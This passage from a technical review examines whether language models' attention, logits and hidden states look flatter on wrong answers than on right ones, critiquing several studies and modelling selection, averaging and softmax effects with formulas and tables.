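The effect size is harder to explain. Sinha and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.15 for the right answers, meaning the gap between the correct option and the distractors was 1.15 standard deviations. This roughly fits the reported averages and standard deviations (0.24 ± 0.08 and 0.16 ± 0.06). But the reported t value is 4.32, while the same figures would give about 7.5 if the two scores varied independently, and at least 5.3 even if one always fell when the other rose. In the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, accuracy was 35.7%, lower than the 43.5% for the whole sample, although a positive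 correlation should normally make it higher.

Sinha and colleagues don't name the model whose attention they measured. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B for several other analyses, but it averaged about 25% on the full benchmark, far below the 43.5% in this sample. Until someone repeats the measurement on a named model, the direction of the result is more credible than its exact size.

The puzzles were also so difficult that the models may have guessed many of their answers. On the mental rotation and paper-folding tasks, their wrong answers did not significantly favor the distractor that most resembled the correct answer. The flat attention in this experiment may therefore be more typical of guesses than of errors that a model makes for a definite reason.

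### Small differences when the model writes its own answer

If the prompt doesn't list any candidates, researchers can still examine attention to the information the model needs. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to translate idioms into equivalent idioms in another language. For the French "mouton de Panurge", for example, the reference answer in English is "follow off a cliff". Some prompts also included a gloss, a short explanation in English such as "blindly follow others".

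Two people assessed 200 answers with a gloss and 200 without. After they excluded unusable output, 189 answers remained in each condition. The model got 123 right with a gloss and 53 without. For each answer, the researchers calculated the attention mass on the idiom and on the gloss, averaged over all heads and layers.

| Attention to | Prompt | Median, right answers | Median, wrong answers | Cliff's δ | q |
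|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | With gloss | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| Idiom | With gloss | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.250 |
| Idiom | Without gloss | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.087 |

Attention to the gloss was slightly weaker when the model was wrong, and attention to the idiom showed no reliable difference. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Cliff's δ is the share in which the right answer has the higher value minus the share in which the wrong answer does. A δ of 0.24 means that the right answer had more attention on the gloss in about 62% of pairs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.62. The q value is a p value corrected for multiple tests.

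These results are close to flat only in a loose sense, because the gloss and the idiom are sources of information, not candidate answers. Averaging may also have hidden larger changes in a few heads. When Ye and colleagues compared the most active heads with and without a gloss, only 32% of the heads on either list appeared on both, compared with 90% for layers. Adding a gloss thus changed which heads were most active much more than which layers were. Right and wrong answers may differ in a similar way, but the averages can't show it.

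Ye and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into literal translations, phrases with the right meaning that weren't idioms, and other answers with the wrong meaning. Without a gloss, the median attention to the idiom was 0.06 for phrases with the right meaning, the same as for right answers, and 0.05 for the other two kinds of error. The difference between the kinds of error was significant. Combining all errors into one group obscured the similarity between right answers and phrases with the right meaning. With a gloss, the three kinds of error didn't differ significantly, but only six of those errors were literal translations.

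### Attention to the wrong part of the prompt

When the model answers wrongly, attention can also be strong but fall on the wrong text. In the persuasion experiments by Sun, Kong and colleagues, for example, attention moved to a wrong option after the researchers added a misleading passage. The questions were the same before and after, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the shift.

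Text in the prompt can mislead a model even when it isn't one of the answer options. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in the Noise*, where "distractors" means irrelevant material in the prompt rather than wrong answer options. Adding irrelevant text that resembled the question reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's average score on 11 benchmarks from 58.4 to 32.7.

To examine attention, the researchers gave this model simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. One prompt mentions a cat and a dog, then says there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. The model attended much more to the irrelevant text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The researchers show this comparison in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

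Attention may not have caused the errors, since irrelevant text may attract more attention on the problems that are hardest for other reasons. In other tests by the same team, models wrote longer reasoning and made more mistakes when the irrelevant text was more similar to the question. The researchers also point out that a model may attend to irrelevant text to rule it out, so attention to it isn't always a bad sign.

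In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) use prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer is always "Yes", even if X is false. One false claim is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. With the verb "believe", accuracy averaged 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones.

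The researchers measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token that fell on the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. Among questions with false claims, this share was higher when the model went on to answer wrongly than when it answered correctly. This was true in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference at equal claim length |
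|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.0288 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.0154 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.0122 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.0032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.0059 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |

The last column is a check on length. Attention mass tends to grow with length, so the difference could arise simply because models made more mistakes on long claims. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted the equation

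$$\text{attention share}=b_0+b_1\cdot\text{wrong}+b_2\cdot\text{length}$$

for each model, where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and length is the number of tokens in the claim. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates the difference between right and wrong answers for claims of equal length. It was significant in the same nine models. In Qwen 3.5 27B, it was about 30% smaller than the unadjusted difference of 0.022, so length accounted for part of the effect in that model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment changed almost nothing.

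The equation doesn't control for other properties of a claim, such as how familiar or how obviously false it is. An absurd claim might attract more attention and also make the model more likely to answer "No". Two of the ten models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, made so few mistakes that their averages for wrong answers come from only 23 and 25 questions.

The model in this experiment has to read the claim to answer at all, but whether the claim is true doesn't matter to the task. The written reasoning suggests that models often checked its truth anyway, and more attention to a false claim went with wrong answers. In *G-IdiomAlign*, by contrast, more attention to the gloss went with right answers, because the gloss helped. Researchers therefore can't interpret the amount of attention a piece of text gets without knowing what the text contributes to the task.

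Nguyen and Salim averaged over every head and layer and still found clear differences in most models, so averaging may weaken a signal but doesn't always remove it.

### Attention that looks the same

Models can also make mistakes without any visible change in how widely their attention is spread. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often the word "apple" appears in a list. One list repeated "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and another had nine apples and a banana. One possible explanation for counting errors is that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words, so the model doesn't process the whole list. To test this, Venkatesh measured the entropy of the last token's attention over the ten words, averaged over all layers.

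| Model | Ten apples: answer | Ten apples: entropy | Nine apples and a banana: answer | Nine apples and a banana: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Wrong | 2.17 | Wrong | 2.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Wrong | 2.14 | Wrong | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Wrong | 2.05 | Wrong | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Right | 2.04 | Wrong | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | 2.13 | Wrong | 2.12 |

If these values use natural logarithms, the maximum for ten words is 2.30, so attention was spread quite evenly in every case. Venkatesh concludes that collapsing attention can't explain the errors.

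The comparison is narrower than the paper suggests. In the caption to the entropy figures, the list of ten apples is the one that models fail on and the list with the banana is the one they get right. But all five models got the list with the banana wrong. Only the two larger Qwen models got the list of apples right, and their entropy differed by just 0.01 between the two lists. The other three models got both lists wrong, so their similar values can't be used to compare right and wrong answers. Each figure also comes from a single prompt.

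The average entropy also hides changes in individual layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the banana lowered the entropy by 0.16 in layer 18 and by 0.24 in layer 34. In 10 of the 36 layers, the banana received much more attention than the average apple, typically two to four times as much. The model therefore attended to the banana differently from the apples, but the average entropy did not reflect this, and the model still answered 10.

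Attention can also change even when its average doesn't, because an average can hide changes over time, such as the fluctuations in attention entropy that *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* found on wrong answers.

Venkatesh also trained linear probes to read the number of repetitions from the hidden state at the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's predictions explained 99.7% of the variation in the true count at the layer where the wrong answer took the lead. Venkatesh concludes that the model had the right count and failed to use it. But the prompts differed only in the list, so a longer list always meant a longer prompt. A probe could predict the count from prompt length even if the model had never counted the repetitions.

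### Do wrong solutions look different from right ones?

Researchers can test whether hidden states differ on errors by having a model solve the same problem many times and comparing the solutions, so that differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the result. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Makes Might* with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They calculated the cosine similarity between the last-layer hidden states of correct solutions, at matching distances from the marker that introduces the final answer.

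| Position in the solution | Typical cosine between correct solutions |
|---|---|
| During the reasoning | 0.4 |
| Last token before the answer marker | 0.84 |
| Answer | Above 0.9 |

The solutions used different steps, and their hidden states became similar only as they approached the common answer, then less similar after it. At the last token before the marker, the hidden states of two correct solutions were more similar than those of a correct and a wrong solution. So the hidden state contains some information that distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones before the model writes the answer.

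That information may only indicate which answer is coming, not whether it is right. Correct solutions to a problem share an answer that wrong solutions don't have. If the correct answer is 42, two solutions that are about to give 42 should resemble each other more than either resembles one that is about to give 17. Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to the shared answer. A better test of correctness would compare the similarity among solutions that agree on 42 with the similarity among solutions that agree on 17. If the two groups were equally similar internally, similarity would show only that solutions share an answer.

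In Mehta and Datta's agent experiments, hidden-state similarity between runs didn't show whether the agent was right. But they measured it at an intermediate step, and the result could be different just before the answer.

The values above 0.9 at the answer itself are even less informative, because correct solutions have nearly the same text there. These values don't show that right and wrong solutions are also similar at that point, since a wrong solution has different text there.

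During reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model when its correct solutions had similar hidden states before the answer. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on eight mathematics benchmarks from 52.0% to 58.2%. The method needs an answer key to determine which solutions should have similar hidden states. Without one, choosing the group of solutions with the most similar hidden states would probably amount to choosing the most common answer.

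### Logits on right and wrong answers

The gold margin at the last layer is negative for every wrong answer by definition, so its sign there adds no information. It is more useful to measure the layer at which the margin turns negative, or the size of the top-two margin on errors.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to track the margin between the right and wrong counts across layers. In the three models that failed to count ten apples, the wrong number established its lead only after about 85–93% of the layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, "8" overtook the alternatives at layer 14 of 16, though the correct "10" stayed among the five highest-scoring tokens to the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, the wrong answer, "14", led at layer 22, "10" led at layers 24 and 25, and "14" regained the lead at layer 26. The final logits alone would not show these changes.

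The margin stayed positive in the two models that counted the apples correctly. But Qwen2.5 splits "10" into two tokens, so the logit lens can't track that answer directly, which makes the comparison with Llama less exact than it appears.

The top-two margin depends on the kind of error. The AUROC values in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* suggest that wrong answers that stay the same when the options are reordered tend to have larger margins than unstable answers, but smaller margins than stable right answers. An average over all errors would mix stable and unstable wrong answers.

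In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues added up to ten irrelevant passages to each prompt, and the entropy of the output rose steadily as they added more. They averaged the entropy of the ten most uncertain tokens in each response, so the measure covers the wording of the reasoning as well as the choice of an answer. They also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the result doesn't show whether entropy is higher when the model is wrong.

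If right and wrong answers aren't measured separately, the rise in average entropy has more than one possible explanation. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 0.5 bits and wrong answers 1.5 bits. If the share of wrong answers increases from 20% to 40%, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.9 bits, although neither group has changed. The average would rise by the same amount if every response became 0.2 bits more uncertain and the share of errors stayed at 20%. High entropy is a sign of error in the first case, but in the second it is mainly a sign that the prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text.

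## Why would the signals flatten on errors?

Signals can be flatter on wrong answers even if the model works the same way as when it is right. Close decisions go wrong more often than clear ones, so many errors come from close decisions. A measurement can also miss a signal that exists, and some processes inside a model can leave the candidates nearly equal.

### Close calls go wrong more often

Suppose each question has two candidates, and the gold margin *G* varies between questions along a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model is wrong whenever *G* is below zero. With two candidates, the top-two margin is the absolute value of *G*, and its averages on wrong and right answers are

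$$E\big[|G|\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]=\sigma\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)}-\mu,\qquad E\big[|G|\,\big|\,\text{right}\big]=\mu+\sigma\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the error rate is Φ(−1), or about 16%. The average margin is 0.2420/0.1587 − 1 ≈ 0.53 on wrong answers and 1 + 0.2420/0.8413 ≈ 1.29 on right ones. Only 14% of the wrong answers have a margin above 1, compared with 59% of the right ones. The wrong answers in this example come from the lower tail of the same curve as the right ones, not from a separate way of failing, and most of that tail lies close to zero.

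The table repeats the calculation for other means, with the standard deviation still at 1. All these figures are calculated from invented parameters, not measured.

| Mean gold margin | Error rate | Average margin, wrong answers | Average margin, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.37 | 2.06 |
| −3 | 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.28 |

The argument comes from research on decisions by people and animals. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* describes the two-candidate case, where the evidence for each candidate follows a normal distribution and the correct one has the higher mean. The difference between the two amounts of evidence is also normal, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first assumption for the margin. In *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) define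 confidence as the probability that the chosen option is correct, given the evidence behind the decision.

In the standard version of this theory, as decisions get easier, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. The margins in the first three rows of the table follow this pattern, which researchers call the folded X after the shape of the two lines on a chart. In people the fall can be slight. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports that average confidence in wrong answers fell from 2.74 on a difficult task to 2.68 on an easy one, while confidence in right answers rose from 3.39 to 3.66.

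### The same pattern in language models

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for the folded X in answer logits. In one task, the model saw two patches of visual noise and had to say which had the higher contrast. The researchers varied the difference in contrast and drew new noise for every image, so even images of equal difficulty produced different logits. The fitted slopes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply that the margin grew by about 3.2 on right answers and shrank by about 0.4 on wrong ones as the contrast difference rose from 0 to 0.4.

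The pattern also appeared when the model judged sizes and shapes, and in two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, except that Gemma 3's margin on errors stayed level in the contrast task. In a text-only task, Qwen judged which of two cities has the larger population. It got only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right, but its margins still formed a folded X.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared answers to equally hard questions, and larger margins still went with more right answers. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the narrow margins on errors, even though hard questions produce both small margins and mistakes. Among equally hard questions, the answers that happen to fall near the boundary are the most likely to end up on the wrong side of it.

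*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that a normal distribution described the confidence scores of four models well, but the spread of the scores differed between models. Selection should make margins vary more on right answers than on wrong ones. In the example with a mean of 1, the standard deviations are 0.79 and 0.45. The confidence scores varied more on right answers in two of the four models, about equally in one, and more on wrong answers in the other. The comparison is loose, because a general confidence score isn't a margin between two candidates, but it suggests that a single bell curve is too simple.

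A researcher can test whether selection is enough to explain flat attention on errors, such as that in *Mind's Eye*, by comparing wrong answers with right answers that have the same top-two margin. If selection is enough, attention should be equally flat in both groups, and any remaining difference would need another explanation. Even if the difference disappears, the test doesn't show why those decisions were close.

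### When easier questions produce larger margins on errors

*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) showed by simulation that confidence in errors doesn't always fall as decisions get easier. The standard theory assumes that the observer can't tell how easy each decision is. The paper's counterexample is a driver in heavy rain, who is unsure of a traffic light's colour partly because they can see the rain. If an observer has reliable information about difficulty, the best estimate of confidence rises as decisions get easier, for both right and wrong answers.

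The table above shows how this could happen with logits. Suppose a model recognises one kind of question as easy and doubles all its logits on those questions. If the mean margin was 2 before the doubling, wrong answers would have an average margin of about 0.75 after it, which is more than the 0.53 on harder questions with a mean margin of 1. Wrong answers would still have smaller margins than right ones within each kind of question, but pooling the two kinds would make the difference harder to see.

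Kumaran and colleagues found something similar with CLEVR, a set of questions about images of computer-generated scenes, when they blurred the images to different degrees. In three of four analyses, margins on wrong answers stayed about level as the images became clearer, and in the fourth they grew. A model that detects the blur could behave like the driver in the rain. But they point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so this experiment can't show whether the theory fails.

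### Questions that favour a wrong answer

Selection gives errors narrow margins only if the mean gold margin is positive. In the last row of the table, where the mean is −3, the model is almost always wrong and its errors have an average margin of 3.00. Its few right answers have an average margin of only 0.28.

A real test probably mixes both kinds of question. If 95% of questions have a mean of 1 and 5% have a mean of −3, the average margin on errors is 1.14, slightly below the 1.29 on right answers. If 10% of questions have a mean of −3, the average margin on errors rises to 1.55, which is above the average on right answers. The questions with a mean of −3 would then produce about 41% of all errors, though most errors would still be close calls.

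A preference for a particular response can make the mean negative. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which of two circles was larger. When the circles were the same size, Qwen chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time. The lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger before the model chose both equally often. When the lower circle was larger by less than that, the model was wrong more often than right.

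*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another source by splitting each logit into a baseline part, which comes from the average hidden state over many prompts, and a contextual part, which comes from what is specific to the current prompt. Suppose the baseline part is 3.5 higher for Sydney than for Canberra, and the contextual part is 0.5 higher for Canberra. The gold margin is then −3, even though the contextual part favours the correct answer.

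To separate two kinds of errors, Rana (2026) asked four models factual questions without options in *The Shape of Wisdom*, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. He counted a wrong answer to a question without options as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of four option orders. Near misses made up 52–60% of the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only 6% of those of Llama-3.2-1B.

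The rank of the correct answer in the model's output probabilities distinguished near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82, compared with only 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Low confidence in a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model nearly chose the correct one, because the probability may instead be spread over several wrong answers.

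### Signals that averages hide

Averaging attention over all heads dilutes a signal that appears in only a few of them. For example, a lead of 0.75 for one option in one head out of 1,024 becomes about 0.0007 in the average. If the heads vary independently by similar amounts, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of only √1,024, or 32, so the signal is 32 times weaker relative to the noise than in the one useful head. Variation that all heads share, such as a bias toward the last option, doesn't shrink at all.

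This dilution affects right and wrong answers equally, so it can't create a difference between them by itself. But it can make a signal that is only moderately weaker on errors look absent there. If the head's preference were 0.75 on right answers and 0.40 on wrong ones, the average might reach statistical significance only on the right ones. A researcher can check for dilution by choosing individual heads, such as the select-and-copy heads, on one set of questions and examining them on another. If these heads clearly favour the chosen answer on errors, the averaging produced the flat result.

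Averaging over questions causes a different problem, because errors that tilt in opposite directions cancel, as they may have done in *Mind's Eye*. Selection can bring about this kind of cancellation. Suppose that attention, in suitable units, favours the correct answer by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, as the gold margin does, and that the two have a correlation of *r*. On errors, the gold margin averages −0.53, which is 1.53 below its overall mean. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the average attention difference on errors is

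$$1-1.53\,r$$

With a correlation of about 0.66, the average attention signal would be zero on errors and 1.19 on right answers. Individual errors would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A signal that follows the output imperfectly can therefore average zero on errors without being flat on many of them.

Averaging by option letter can also flatten the signals. Suppose that attention is 0.4 on the chosen answer and 0.2 on each of three others, and that the model wrongly chooses A, B, C and D equally often. Each letter then receives an average of 0.25. Grouping the candidates by role (chosen answer, correct answer and other distractors) before averaging avoids this.

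If the differences cancel out in the average, a chart of individual errors will show large differences on both sides of zero. Averaging the absolute differences prevents cancellation. But noise makes absolute differences positive too, so they need a baseline, such as the difference between two distractors the model didn't choose.

### Readings at the wrong place or time

Rana measured how often a hidden state at the end of the prompt identified the answer the model later gave. For each possible answer, he averaged the states from other questions on which the model had given that answer to get a centroid. He then checked which centroid was closest to the state of a new question. He had rescaled the states first so that a few large dimensions, which also push raw cosines towards 1, wouldn't dominate the distances.

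In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest centroid matched the model's answer on 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other three models showed a similar jump within one layer, but at different depths. The jump came 47% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, so reading both models at 60% of their depth would detect the choice in Llama and largely miss it in Qwen. A search for an option's letter can also come too early if the model settles on the option's content first.

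Measuring at the wrong layer or token position weakens the signal on all answers, but more so on errors if the model settles on wrong answers later than on right ones. In Venkatesh's counting experiments, for example, the wrong number took a lasting lead only near the end of the network. Repeating the measurement at every layer and several token positions can test this explanation. If the signal at a later layer is as clear on errors as on right answers, the first measurement was taken too early.

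When a model reasons in writing, the signals can also be measured too late. Kumaran and colleagues found that the answer logits of Gemini Flash 3 became saturated once the model had stated its answer, which leaves little difference between confident and hesitant answers. They therefore cut off each reasoning trace at 90% of its length and had the model answer from what it had written so far. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from its accuracy after the full reasoning.

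### Components that push for different answers

The candidates may also end up nearly level because parts of the model push for different answers. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found such a conflict in a very simple task in *Failure by Interference*. They gave seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters prompts like this one:

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

The model has to close all the open parentheses, three in this case. Its vocabulary has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so these four are the candidates.

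All the models were almost perfect with one or two parentheses. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four parentheses, while Llama2-7b scored 1%, Pythia-6.9b 83% and CodeLlama-7b 87%. Size alone didn't determine the results, since GPT-2 XL also scored 0% with three parentheses, while the smaller GPT-2 Medium scored 93%.

The researchers then examined what each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward networks adds to the four logits. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as much support as any of the other three. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for only one number of parentheses, six for two numbers, and one for all four. That last head was close to 100% accurate for every number, so the model contained a nearly perfect solution even though its output averaged 96% accuracy. The head mainly attended to the name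 of the first function whose parenthesis was still open.

Most components support several candidates at once, which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector *v* to the hidden state, multiplied by a coefficient *m* that depends on the prompt. Its contribution to the margin between two tokens with unembedding rows $w_3$ and $w_4$ is

$$m\,v\cdot(w_4-w_3)$$

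If *v* supports the tokens for three and four parentheses about equally, a larger coefficient raises both logits and barely separates them. One CodeLlama neuron has a negative coefficient when the answer is one parenthesis and a positive coefficient when the answer is four. The neuron therefore helps distinguish one from four, but when it supports four parentheses it also supports three.

Rai and colleagues found no component that reliably supported a token only when that token was right. This is partly because they count a token as supported if its score is at least half the component's highest score. A component that gives 1.0 to the right token and 0.6 to its neighbour would rank them correctly but still count as imprecise.

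To test whether the reliable heads were being outweighed, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the best-ranked heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads worked in every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed with four parentheses. Strengthening feed-forward neurons had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

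Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama2-7b's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. The method also raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL remained at 0% on addition. When the researchers strengthened ten reliable heads in GPT-2 Medium, it solved nearly all the prompts with four parentheses, but its accuracy fell to 4% when they also strengthened five heads that work at earlier positions in the text.

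The steering results indicate how strong the hidden support for the right answer was. If the selected heads contribute *s* to the gold margin *G*, multiplying their output by α changes the margin to

$$G+(\alpha-1)s$$

With α no greater than 2, the answer can change from wrong to right only if *s* is larger than the deficit. This calculation is approximate, because strengthening a head also changes what later layers receive. It shows that the reliable heads had substantial influence, but Rai and colleagues didn't remove the unreliable components to see whether the errors would disappear. They also acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

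Conflict between components doesn't always leave a small margin. If the right answer has support of 2.0 and a wrong one has 2.1, the gold margin is −0.1, but if the wrong one has 5.0, the margin is −3. Rai and colleagues don't report the margins on errors. A model that fails on every prompt of one kind probably favors the wrong token consistently, so their 0% scores resemble the questions with a negative mean more than a series of errors with small margins.

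A researcher can distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence by comparing the sum of the components' absolute contributions with their net sum. Contributions of +1.5, +0.5, −1.2 and −1.0 add up to −0.2, but their absolute values add up to 4.2. Contributions of +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 also add up to −0.2, but their absolute values add up to only 0.4. Both sets produce the same logit margin, but the first includes strong evidence on both sides and the second includes almost none. Components may also oppose each other on right answers, so the comparison should include right answers with equally small margins.

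### Options that resemble each other

Near-synonymous options can also flatten attention. If two options have nearly the same wording, their hidden states and keys will often be similar. For a query *q*, the difference between the scores of two keys can't exceed

$$\frac{\|q\|\,\|k_1-k_2\|}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose the query vector has length 10, the two keys differ by a vector of length 0.5, and *d* is 128. The scores then differ by at most 0.44, so one option can receive at most about 1.6 times as much attention as the other. This calculation ignores position encoding, which can also make the scores differ. The limit applies to each head separately, and later layers can amplify a small difference, so similar options can still produce letter logits that are far apart.

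Similar wording should produce a tie between two options rather than all four, including when the model answers correctly. To test whether similarity causes the tie, a researcher can replace the similar wrong answer with an unrelated one and leave everything else unchanged. If it does, attention to the two options should then differ.

### Attention spread over a long prompt

Softmax attention tends to become less concentrated as a prompt gets longer. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by δ, every attention weight *a* over *n* tokens satisfies

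$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le a\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If δ stays below a fixed limit, every weight must approach zero as *n* grows. Veličković and colleagues show that such a limit exists for transformers with a finite vocabulary. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head attended sharply to the largest item in these sets, but its attention spread out as the sets grew.

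The practical effect depends on the head. On a piece of computer code about 4,000 tokens long, δ averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. The formula implies that a head with the average value can't put more than about 7% of its attention on any one token. For the head with the highest value, or for an average head on a prompt of 40 tokens, the formula sets no effective limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same constraint in another way. To receive half the attention, a token needs an advantage of about the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 3.7 for 40 tokens and 8.3 for 4,000. Length is therefore a poor explanation for flat attention in short multiple-choice prompts.

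Length alone also doesn't change the ratio of attention between two candidates, because both weights are divided by the same softmax total, as answer probabilities are. If extra text reduces the attention on Canberra from 0.11 to 0.011 and on Sydney from 0.07 to 0.007, the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.004, but Canberra still receives about 1.6 times as much attention. The signal therefore flattens if a researcher reports raw differences, but not if they divide by the candidates' total.

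Less attention on the candidates doesn't necessarily make the answer worse. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a head's value matrix can remove what irrelevant tokens contribute, and later normalisation can restore the scale of what remains. If the irrelevant tokens do contribute, the information about the candidates becomes weaker relative to everything else.

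Some researchers have tried to prevent the spreading by replacing softmax. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a version that takes input length into account, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. But Veličković and colleagues warn that forcing a trained model to attend only to the highest-scoring item can lower its accuracy, because that item is more likely to be the wrong one on larger inputs.

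A researcher can separate length from the other explanations by adding neutral text to a question without changing its options. If length is the cause, the total attention on the candidates should drop whether the model answers correctly or not, while the ratios between the candidates' shares stay about the same. If the ratios move towards 1, the added text has changed the queries or keys, and the softmax's sum over more tokens can't be the only cause.

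## When does a wrong answer leave a clear internal signal?

Some wrong answers leave a clear internal signal. The correct answer may be readable from the hidden state even though the model outputs another, or the wrong answer's logit may be far above the correct one's. In the Australia example, a probe might read B from the final hidden state while the model outputs C, or C's logit might be 5 above B's rather than 0.4. An average over all errors can hide both patterns because it mixes these cases with near-ties and guesses.

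### Values that a model fails to retrieve

To find out whether models hold answers they don't use, Karim and colleagues worked with prompts that contain the answer. In the two-key task described earlier, the question asks for the value of KEY1, and the value of KEY2 competes with it. In their other task, a single key changes its value:

```
KEY = [alpha]
(filler)
KEY = [beta]
(filler)
KEY = [gamma]
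(filler)
What was the FIRST value of KEY? KEY = [
```

The correct answer is alpha, and the later values compete with it. The candidates are about 50 single-token words, so random guessing would be correct about 2% of the time. The prompts are artificial, and the models in the main experiments had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The table shows how many of Qwen2.5-3B's errors in the two-key task were wrong candidates rather than outputs outside the candidate set. Each row covers 800 prompts.

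| Filler | Tokens of filler | Accuracy | Errors that were wrong candidates | Average gold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the competing value | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% | −1.81 |
| Repeats the competing value | 512 | 0.3% | 97.7% | −7.26 |
| Repeats the competing value | 1,024 | 0.0% | 96.8% | −10.10 |
| Repeats one neutral token | 256 | 2.6% | 20.8% | −4.33 |
| Repeats one neutral token | 512 | 0.0% | 1.3% | −3.46 |
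| Repeats one neutral token | 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −1.83 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that wrong candidates account for most errors in the hard versions of these tasks. That is true for the filler in the first three rows, which inserts the competing value 12 times. They chose this filler to produce such errors. With the neutral filler, the model mostly stopped outputting candidates.

The wrong candidates also scored far above the correct value. Their average gold margin of −10.1 corresponds to odds of more than 20,000 to 1 against the correct value.

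### What a probe recovered from the errors

The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct value from the hidden state at the point where Qwen2.5-3B outputs its answer. They used half of a new set of 800 prompts for training and tested the probe on the wrong-candidate errors in the other half. With 256 tokens of filler in the two-key task, a probe on the final layer identified the correct value on 73.9% of these errors (roughly 150 of 205). A probe on a middle layer identified it on only 8.3%.

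This result is the best of four, and the 2% baseline is lenient. The two-key prompt contains only two values, so a probe that detected which values appeared, but not which key each belonged to, could get about half the answers right by picking one at random.

| Task | Tokens of filler | Probe accuracy on wrong-candidate errors | Guessing among the values in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 73.9% | 50% |
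| Two keys | 512 | 39.0% | 50% |
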